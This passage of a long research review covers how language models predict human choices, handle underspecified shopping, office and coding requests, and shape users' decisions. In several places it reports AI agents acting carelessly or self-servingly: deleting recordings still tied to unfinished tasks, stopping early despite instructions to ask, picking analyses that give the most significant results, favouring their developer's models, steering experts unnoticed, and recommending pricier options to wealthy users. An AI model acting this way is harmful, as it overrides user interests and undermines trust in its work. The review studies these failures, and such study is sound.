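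The study did not collect people's predictions for the same gambles, so it cannot show whether the models did worse than a person would. It cites a 2006 finding that people expect others' choices to be closer to expected value than they are, but still get the direction right. When most people avoid a risk, observers expect them to avoid it, only less strongly. GPT-4o almost always predicted the option with the higher expected value, which suggests a more extreme version of the same error.

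### What newer models choose for themselves

The models in Liu and colleagues' study date from 2024. Studies of newer models have mostly measured which gambles the models themselves take, and these choices have moved closer to maximizing expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a gamble or a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99.2% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and 2.6% when it was lower. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 83.5% and 10.8%, and for the older GPT-4o mini, 82.9% and 53.6%.

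*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with expected-value choice at 0.86 to 1. The correlation for people was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked problems on which people tend to depart from expected value. Conversational models were less consistent, and their choices changed with the order of the options. But they didn't choose much like people either. The highest correlation between any leading model's choices and people's was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

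Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for much of the difference. When Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open model, those trained for mathematics were much closer to expected value and usually slightly less like people. This fits the effect of step-by-step reasoning in the older models.

Bini and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in models from 2023 and 2024. On questions about preferences, such as Kahneman and Tversky's, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus answered four of the six questions as most people do, while the older Claude 2 answered one that way. On questions about beliefs, such as how to update a probability, larger and newer models were more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. The preference results may partly reflect memorization, since the experiments are famous and textbooks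 report how people answered. Ge and colleagues wrote new problems to reduce this risk.

In one of Bini and colleagues' tasks, models saw a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. People in the original experiment had expected recent values to persist for longer than they did, like the sales manager who gives too much weight to one bad March. Smaller models made the same error, while larger ones came close to the correct forecast. If an assistant predicts the manager's unstated expectations by making its own forecast, a more accurate model will be worse at anticipating the manager's mistake.

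A model can also match people on average without choosing as they do. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people. But newer models were less averse to losses than older ones, and their choices were less random than people's.

None of these studies settles whether newer models still mispredict people. Researchers would have to repeat the prediction test with current models to find out. A model could choose by expected value itself and correctly predict that a person would not. In Liu and colleagues' tests, however, the models' choices and predictions erred in the same direction, even though GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included descriptions of Kahneman and Tversky's results.

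### Guessing what other players will do

In strategic games, a player's choice is also evidence of what they expect others to do. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice about 33. If the others all work this out and pick 33, the best choice is about 22. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0, but people rarely take it that far.

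Five models each played 50 times against opponents the prompt described as undergraduates. Each model's average pick was lower than that of real students in the original experiments. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do.

However, a low number can also be a good guess against ordinary opponents. The students averaged 36.7 in the two-thirds game, so the winning number was about 24. If a model was trying to win, dividing its average guess by the fraction gives a rough estimate of the average it expected.

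| | Guess, two-thirds game | Implied average | Guess, one-half game | Implied average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33 | 19.6 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 33 | 20.4 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 24 | 12.7 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 22 | 9.2 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Real students | 36.7 | – | 27.1 | – |

By this measure, Gemini and Llama overestimated the students in both games, Llama by a wide margin. Claude overestimated them in the two-thirds game but was nearly right in the one-half game. The two GPT models came close in the two-thirds game and underestimated the students in the one-half game. The estimate is rough because the prompt also told each model that it had the same skills as its opponents, so some guesses may be attempts to play like a student.

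All five models adjusted to their opponents, picking lower numbers against people at an academic conference than against first-year students. But they missed a much simpler argument in the two-player game, where a player who picks 0 can't lose because two thirds of the average of two numbers is always nearer to the lower one. None of their 500 explanations for their choices in that game included this argument. Current models would probably find it, but it wouldn't help them predict people, most of whom don't choose 0 either.

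*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes a "solver", which finds the best reply, from a "sampler", which reproduces the spread of choices that people make. It cites estimates that people reason about 1.5 steps ahead in strategic games. It also cites a 2026 report that post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, makes models worse at representing how people think. A collaborator needs both abilities because it has to solve the user's problem well while expecting the user to solve it less well, or differently.

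### Training a model on human choices

Researchers can also train a language model directly on what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected text versions of 160 psychology experiments, including choices13k, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They created a model called Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on this data, adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. One of the paper's examples is the gamble from the start of this section, with points in place of thousands of dollars. The participant takes the sure 3 points.

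Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it had not trained on better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average error corresponds to giving the person's real choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted choices better than Llama did in experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning. This suggests that training on more data about human behaviour can correct some of a language model's assumptions about people.

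Critics dispute how Centaur does this. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur mostly did not follow the new instruction and still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, however, so it makes some use of them. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* similarly finds that much of its advantage comes from the sequence of earlier choices, and that without this history it does worse than specialised models on some tasks. An assistant may have no such history when a user faces an unfamiliar decision.

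Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show why a model that predicts people's choices well may still not behave like them. In one task, a player repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice is right on most turns, but it never switches when it plays the game itself. Centaur predicted the next choice well in this task, but when it had to continue from its own choices, some runs never adapted to the swap.

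Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results from letting Centaur play by itself. In a task where players must decide how much to explore, its average score was close to people's (54.1 against 52.8). Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that, despite the similar scores, it did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left. An assistant that only needs to anticipate the user's next step could still use such a model. But this weakness would matter for an assistant that plans further ahead, as AssistanceZero does in Minecraft, because it has to simulate several of the person's actions in a row.

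Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. An assistant would also need to know why people choose as they do. Centaur might correctly predict that someone will take the $3,000 without showing whether they dislike risk or have misunderstood the odds, and they would want the assistant to correct them only if they had misunderstood.

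### False-belief tests

Psychologists use stories like the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children can attribute false beliefs to others. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. A child who understands Sally's false belief will say that Sally will look in the basket. Researchers have given language models many versions of this story, with conflicting results. Liu and colleagues cite one study from 2023 that found evidence of theory of mind in language models and two, from 2022 and 2023, that found evidence against it. Researchers later wrote new stories or altered old ones to make the tests more rigorous. In Gelpí and colleagues' apartment stories, GPT-4 did much worse than people when a character had a false belief.

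By 2026, some researchers doubted that the tests were worth passing. *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where the psychologist Geoff Bird urged researchers to abandon inadequate tests, and participants worked on problems beyond the Sally-Anne test.

The gambling results suggest one reason for doubt. The expected answer to the Sally-Anne test is correct only if Sally acts sensibly on what she believes. A model that predicts rational choices from everyone can therefore pass, even though it mispredicts people who have correct beliefs but don't choose the option with the highest expected value.

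Such a test also points the model towards the belief that matters. If asked whether the sales manager knows that the finance team has corrected the spreadsheet, a model may well say no. But if asked only to write up the quarter's sales, the assistant has to think of that question unprompted, and then decide whether to use the corrected figures, mention the change or ask.

Kim, Islam and Goel, in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, describe SAMI, an assistant that introduces students on an online course at Georgia Tech to others with similar interests. It has served more than 11,000 users, but it can act on wrong inferences about them. If a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as their current location and recommend people there. Users often asked for corrections, so the researchers designed a version that traces the mistake to the step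 that caused it, changes the record and tells the user what it got wrong.

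## Assistants given incomplete requests for shopping, coding and office work

An underspecified request leaves out information an assistant needs to identify the intended task. The assistant can guess what is missing, look for it in the user's files and settings, or ask. Most tests of language models avoid this problem by stating the whole task at the start. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) hid the task from the model and measured how often it could identify the task by talking to a simulated user.

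### From "something to keep him busy" to a toy excavator

In one shopping task, the user wants a toy excavator with an electric universal wheel, for children aged three and over. The vaguest version of the user's opening request is "I need something to keep him busy." A moderately specific version asks for a fun toy that will hold his attention. The most concrete version describes a little kid who loves construction vehicles and finds quiet toys boring.

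Two language models simulate the user. The first plays the shopper and gives short answers without adding unrequested information. It is given the conversation and a note of what the shopper currently wants, which at first contains only the opening request. The second model is given the real product and rewrites the note after each exchange, adding only details that the conversation has plausibly brought up.

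Suppose the assistant asks whether "he" is a child or a pet. The shopper might say he is a little boy, and the second model would add this to the note. If the assistant then asks what the boy likes, the shopper might mention trucks and diggers, which would bring the note closer to the excavator. If it asks about brands instead, the shopper would probably have no preference, and the note would stay the same.

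Dai and colleagues treat the conversation, like the Minecraft game, as a POMDP. The product and the note are hidden from the assistant. At each turn, the assistant sends a message and decides whether to commit, which means announcing its choice and ending the conversation. It has at most 15 turns.

After every turn, the researchers show the assistant 15 candidate products in a separate thread and have it rank them by how likely each is to be the right one. The list never appears in the conversation itself. One candidate is the right product, and the other 14 come from an Amazon search for similar items. The assistant succeeds if the right product is at the top of its ranking when it commits, which would happen 6.7% of the time by chance.

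The office and coding tasks work the same way, except that a language model writes the 14 alternatives. In one office task, an estate agent needs a letter offering to buy a commercial property, and the candidates differ in details such as the client, the address and the deposit. A model that ranked the office and coding candidates without any conversation did no better than chance, so the lists did not reveal the answer.

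### How often the models found the task

The table shows how often 14 models identified the right task, on average.

| | Vague request | Moderately specific request | Concrete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22% | 24% | 28% |
| Office work | 28% | 39% | 88% |
| Coding | 32% | 42% | 78% |

The large improvement in office work and coding is partly due to how the researchers wrote the requests. A concrete office request had to include the file name and the main numbers, which often distinguish one candidate from another. The concrete shopping request describes a child and leaves the assistant to work out the product. In the shopping test, a different toy excavator also counts as a mistake, even if the child would like it just as much.

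After a vague request, GPT-5.4 averaged between 1 and 2.5 turns before committing to an answer in all three kinds of task, while the Gemini and Claude models took about 4 to 6. GPT-5.4 stopped early even though every model was instructed to ask for clarification instead of making assumptions. It identified the right task only 13% of the time in shopping, 22% in office work and 25% in coding.

Longer conversations did not guarantee better results. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine turns but got only 16% of the shopping tasks right. A larger model from the same family did best in shopping (54%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in office work (40%) and coding (61%).

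General ability explains only part of these differences. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% on a product-ranking test with complete requests, but they varied widely at finding out which product a shopper wanted. In office work and coding, a model's ability to do fully specified tasks accounted for about half the variation in how highly it ranked the right task.

The percentages are already dated. Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available, and stronger models have since replaced most of those they tested. A current model that reasons before each reply may ask better questions.

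The researchers also checked their simulated users against real ones. They recruited about 25 people for each of three models and had them describe something they had already bought. The models identified the right product 41% of the time with real users and 42% with simulated ones. These similar results support using the simulation for people who know exactly what they want, but the test did not cover people whose requests are vague because they have not yet formed a specific goal.

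### Why people did better

Dai and colleagues then had 50 people play the assistant in shopping conversations about five products, starting from concrete requests. People chose the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model, GLM-5.1, and about 25% for the median model.

With so few conversations, the lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance. The lead also varied by product. People were right 67% of the time about an antacid, compared with 38% for the best model, but 13 of the 14 models were more accurate than people about dog treats.

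People did worse than every model on the study's combined score, which is

1.5 × rank score − 0.02 × number of turns

The rank score is 1 if the right product comes first in the final ranking and 0 if it comes last. People averaged 0.64 on the combined score, while the models averaged between 0.70 and 1.10. Since 15 turns lower the score by only 0.3 points, long conversations cannot explain the whole gap between people and the best models. People who missed the right product must have ranked it lower than those models did. This difference matters little if the assistant buys one product, but it would matter if the assistant offered a shortlist.

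The researchers gave the models transcripts of people's conversations to find out whether people had asked better questions than the models or drawn better conclusions from the answers. With the transcripts, the median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models did better than the people who had held the conversations.

The models could therefore infer the product about as well as people could once they had the right information, but they were worse at getting it. The test does not show how much of the difference came from asking better questions and how much from asking more.

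### Choosing a question by information gain

One way to choose a question is to estimate how much the answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −sum over candidates of p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each candidate, and the result is in bits. Eight equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the list are enough to find the right one. The expected information gain of a question is

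current entropy − sum over possible answers of P(answer) × entropy after that answer

Suppose the assistant has narrowed the options to eight equally likely toys: four construction vehicles, two puzzles and two musical instruments.

| Question | Toys left after each possible answer | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it for a child? | 8 | 0 bits |
| Is it this particular excavator? | 1 or 7 | 0.54 bits |
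| Does he like construction vehicles? | 4 or 4 | 1 bit |
| What kind of toy does he like? | 4, 2 or 2 | 1.5 bits |

The last question is equally likely to leave four toys, with an entropy of 2 bits, or two toys, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits, so the question removes half of the original 3 bits.

This assumes that the user can answer. If there is a 40% chance that they do not know what kind of toy he likes, the expected gain falls to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 bits. The assistant should then ask about construction vehicles instead, if the user is sure to know that answer.

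Calculating information gain requires a list of candidates and their probabilities. In Dai and colleagues' test, the assistant would have to generate its own list, because it does not see the 15 products. Information gain also treats all distinctions as equally important. Finding out which of two nearly identical excavators the user has in mind is worth a full bit, even if they would be happy with either. Assistance games avoid this by valuing a question according to how much the answer would improve the result.

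Dai and colleagues used entropy to measure how much five of the models learned from their conversations. Over about nine turns in the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-9B reduced its uncertainty by 29% of the maximum possible for 15 candidates, or about 1.1 bits, which is roughly what one good yes-or-no question can provide. GPT-5.4 gained almost no information before committing.

Lower entropy shows only that a model has become more certain. In 53% of the conversations in one set, Qwen3.5-9B ended up confident (entropy below the median) in the wrong product.

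### Rewarding questions during training

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single replies. A clarifying question does not complete the task, so it can get a lower rating than a plausible answer, even if it would lead to a better result later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each reply according to how the rest of the conversation is likely to go. After each possible reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average over these continuations of

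task success − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty increases with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to 1 point. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty for length, and interactivity is left out. If a direct answer has a 40% chance of being right and a penalty of 0.1, its expected reward is 0.3. If asking a question first raises the chance of success to 80% but doubles the penalty, the expected reward is 0.6, so the assistant would learn to ask. If it were rewarded only for the immediate reply, the question would get no credit for task success.

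Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in this way and compared it with the same model given only a prompt to ask questions. The trained model solved 16.5% of a set of hard maths problems, while the prompted model solved 12.5%, and the trained model wrote about a fifth less text. On coding problems, the trained model scored 13% versus 11%. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, which suggests that telling a model to ask questions does not teach it when asking is useful.

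The largest gain was in interactivity, but the training partly rewarded interactivity. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant gives better evidence. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time on average.

Dai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B on their shopping tasks. One learned to imitate successful conversations selected from several attempts at each task. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the higher it ranked the right product when it committed to an answer. The table shows results for vague requests that were not in the training set.

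| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| Wrong and confident | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Wrong and uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| Average number of turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

Reinforcement learning reduced confident mistakes by 34 percentage points, but about three quarters of that drop came from the model making mistakes with less confidence, and only about 8 points came from more right answers. The model's uncertainty was more realistic after training, but it often still gave an answer while unsure when it could have asked another question.

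Better-calibrated uncertainty can still help if the assistant acts on it, for instance by warning the user before a purchase. In this study, the researchers took their confidence measurements from the separate ranking thread, which the user never sees. On the five products that people had also tried, the version trained by reinforcement learning was still right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

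### Constraints the assistant can find for itself

Sometimes the missing information is already on the user's device. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) used 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone to test whether AI agents look for it. In each scenario, the user makes a simple request that depends on something they have not mentioned. The agent can inspect the phone's apps and settings but cannot ask the user anything.

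In one scenario, someone asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but in stereo each person would hear only one channel, so the agent also needs to turn on mono audio. The phone's balance is set well to the right, which would make one earbud much quieter, so the agent has to centre it. Turning on mono audio pauses the podcast, so the agent must also press play again.

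The user assumes both people will be able to hear the podcast properly, and has no reason to say so. Of the attempts by 11 models, 89% turned on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance. The command that checks whether mono audio is on also reports the balance, so the information was easy to find.

An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement. When the study came out in February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, although it met 73% of the individual requirements on average. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 53.2%, the highest result on the *Implicit intelligence* leaderboard run by Labelbox, the researchers' employer. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower, at 45.9% and 43.9%, although the margins of error are nearly 7 points. The leaderboard does not yet include the strongest models of late 2026.

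An agent with a high overall score can still be careless in some situations. In another scenario, a user asks the agent to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six recordings are past the 90-day retention limit, but two of those four are attached to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Gemini 3 Flash checked the app and kept the two recordings. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which both had much higher overall scores, went by date alone and deleted all four.

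Many failures came from acting before checking. In scenarios where the phone was playing through another device, agents changed the phone's own settings 73% of the time without finding out where the sound or video was going. For example, when a user asked for captions during a lecture that was playing through an Apple TV, most agents turned them on for the phone instead.

The pass rates don't show how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected difficult ones. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one met every requirement. They also had to decide what users would expect. When a user asks for a youth sports team's details to send to a tournament organiser, for example, the agent is supposed to leave out home addresses. The researchers acknowledge that expectations about personal data vary between cultures,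 although independent reviewers had to agree on every scenario.

### Missing details in code and longer tasks

A programming assistant can both inspect the user's files and ask questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how well agents do this, using 500 real reports of software problems. They had a language model shorten each report, removing details such as error messages and code. Agents then tried to fix the problem with the full report, the short report alone, or the short report and a simulated user who had the full one.

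When the instructions required agents to ask questions, the answers made up for much of the missing detail. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 54%.

Agents rarely asked anything unless they were instructed to. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a random mix of full and short reports and made questions optional. A mild prompt said they could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said that asking was critical to success.

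| | Short reports with no questions, mild prompt | Full reports with needless questions, mild prompt | Short reports with no questions, strong prompt | Full reports with needless questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 became better at distinguishing the two kinds of report. Llama started asking about nearly everything, while Qwen never asked under either prompt. An instruction to ask more often therefore helps only if the model can already detect missing information.

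The models also differed in what they asked when they had to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about what it could not find there. It got nearly as much information from about four questions per problem as Qwen got from six. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that a person reporting a problem might not know. As in the toy example, a question that would distinguish well between the possibilities is little help if the user cannot answer it.

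*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks, such as workplace jobs that involve several programs. The researchers removed one or two details from each task's instructions to create 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on them to see which details mattered. Some omissions made the agents fail every time, but the agents could reliably fill in other missing details.

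Researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 on one set of 100 tasks, chosen from those the model could do. It completed all 100 with full instructions, 47 with incomplete instructions, and 78 when the instructions were incomplete but it could question a simulated user. A task counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

Models that rarely asked questions benefited little from being able to ask them. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts, and its success rate stayed at 79%.

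Pu and colleagues also found that a vague reference could cause more trouble than a missing one. When the instructions mentioned "the file" without specifying which one, agents often picked one and carried on. They were more likely to notice that they needed to ask if no file was mentioned. The sales manager in the first section might likewise cause more trouble by mentioning "the spreadsheet" than by leaving it out.

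### The cost of asking too often

Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent would consider the burden of interrupting a user by varying what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about how busy the user was. When it couldn't ask questions, the model achieved an average of 39.3% of the goals in each task. The table shows how much it improved when it could ask.

| What the instructions said about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Improvement in percentage points |
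|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

The version without any information about the user asked 62 more questions than the version for a very busy user and scored 6.6 points higher. A further 80 questions added only 2.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from a moderate number of questions, though this result comes from one model on one set of tasks.

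The agent asked questions most often when a missing detail was critical and the user was waiting to help, and least often when the detail did not matter and the user was busy. This suggests that it could distinguish, to some extent, which questions were worth asking. However, its lower score with a very busy user shows that it also failed to ask some useful ones.

An assistant that asks more questions can also ask worse ones. A language model reviewed the conversations and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything. The most common fault across all the models was poor wording, especially combining several questions into one.

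*PACT*, a method for household robots that He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, describe, builds the cost of a question into training. Before helping, the robot can ask what the person is trying to do or which task they need help with. It saves the answers for later days. In simulated homes, robots that could ask gave more accurate help than robots that always guessed. He and colleagues measure the trade-off by

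utility = accuracy / (1 + average number of questions per step)

Under this formula, a robot that is right 60% of the time without asking has a utility of 0.6. If it asks one question every ten steps, it has to be right 66% of the time to do equally well. If it asks one question at every step, its utility is at most 0.5, even if it is always right.

This is a reasonable measure when mistakes are minor, such as fetching the wrong cup. It is much less suitable for the interview recordings, where a short question could prevent a permanent loss. The inconvenience of a question should be weighed against the harm of the mistake it might prevent, but the formula counts every mistake equally.

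An assistant can also reduce interruptions by remembering what it has learned. *π-Bench* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each professional works with the assistant over 20 sessions and has requirements they do not state at first, such as a file-naming convention they set weeks earlier. The assistant gets credit for meeting a requirement without being told or for asking a question that reveals it. Otherwise, the professional eventually states the requirement, and the assistant gets no credit.

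GPT-5.4 had the highest average on this measure, at 67%. With the simulated researcher, it discovered 46% of the unstated requirements but completed 66% of the items on the task checklists. The researcher had to supply the other 54% of the requirements, and a score for finished work alone would not show that effort.

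## Decisions settled by the assistant's own assumptions

The methods described so far treat a person's choices as evidence of what the person wants. But an assistant that drafts, recommends and explains also influences those choices. If the sales manager accepts a report that counts returned goods as sales, they may agree with that definition or never have thought about it.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested that assumption by randomly assigning opinions to an agent and counting how often experts adopted them.

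### An agent with randomly assigned opinions

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment, analysed data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate the service's effect on productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%.

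The analysis involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Compare farms' output, adjusting for their differences | Compare how farms' output changed over time |
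| Farms to assess | All members | Only those that enrolled |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Competent analysts often disagree about such choices. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 research teams estimated the effect of one policy from the same data, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points.

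The choice of measure can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per dollar then rises by only 1.9% (1.06 / 1.04 = 1.019). An analyst who measures yield per hectare would recommend the service, while one who measures yield per dollar would recommend ending it.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, which the researchers call its lean. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option. Participants did not know about the lean. Because the lean was random, a consistent difference between people whose agents leaned opposite ways must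 come from the agent.

Across the four analytical decisions, participants followed the lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The table shows the preregistered effects, although the researchers registered them after the first 17 participants had started.

| What the lean might affect | Effect in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
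| Abandoning a position already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |

The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have influenced the recommendation mainly through those earlier decisions, which affected whether the estimated gain was large enough for the board.

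This is a problem for the way people usually divide work with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Choosing a productivity measure can settle a decision about what to do, even though it looks like a decision about how to do it.

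### Persuaded or going along

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that the agent had been told which side to take.

Some participants may have been persuaded, since those who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Others may have gone along without forming a view. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and on 77% of decisions, the agent gave its opinion before they gave theirs.

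The repeated arguments fit both explanations. People who were persuaded would give the reasons that persuaded them, and people who just went along could borrow the agent's reasons when asked for their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to separate the two explanations. Asking participants to make the same decisions again some weeks later, without the agent, would help distinguish them.

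Whether an analyst was persuaded or just went along affects what an assistant can learn from their choice. A persuaded analyst now believes that yield per hectare is the better measure, though perhaps after hearing only one side. If the analyst just went along, the choice shows only that they did not object.

People may also be unable to report what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did, but the students admitted the influence and the estate agents largely denied it.

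Fifty people are enough to establish an effect as large as 72 points. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, but a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between groups. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Experts working in their own field might hold firmer views.

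The agent was told to take a side, so an ordinary agent might argue less insistently, but it would still favor some options. Without an assigned position, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips in the trial pushed analysts in different directions, but a shared default would push them all the same way, and their agreement could then look like independent confirmation.

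Other studies have found preferences that nobody assigned to the AI. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents repeated David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. The agents chose each main option for measuring employment at least twice as often when it gave the most statistically significant result. They also treated one measure as a default, choosing it 39% of the time even when it did not give the most significant result. *The Quiet Bundling* found that Claude preferred to build software on Anthropic's models even when told that GPT would be better.

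### When the assistant guesses correctly that someone is rich

An assistant can also go wrong by acting on a correct assumption. Personal agents book travel or choose insurance for a user, often with access to the user's email. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments to test whether 13 such agents recommend different things to rich and poor users who make the same request.

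The study used 32 imaginary users, all called Alex, covering every combination of five attributes with two possible values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each user wanted a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a place on a computer science PhD programme. A typical request was "I have a meeting in Chicago", with no mention of money. The agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200, so it could change which options the user saw but not their prices.

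The researchers varied the information available to the agent. In some conditions it had no information about the user, and in others it received a full profile, looked up attributes one at a time, or read some or all of the user's emails. They subtracted the average price recommended to users in financial trouble from the average recommended to wealthy users. The table shows this gap for five of the models when they could look up every attribute.

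| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | No reliable result |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every kind of purchase for which they gave reliable results. For flights and insurance, most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with the choices of an agent that knew nothing about the user, recommended flights cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones. Recommended insurance cost $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer ones.

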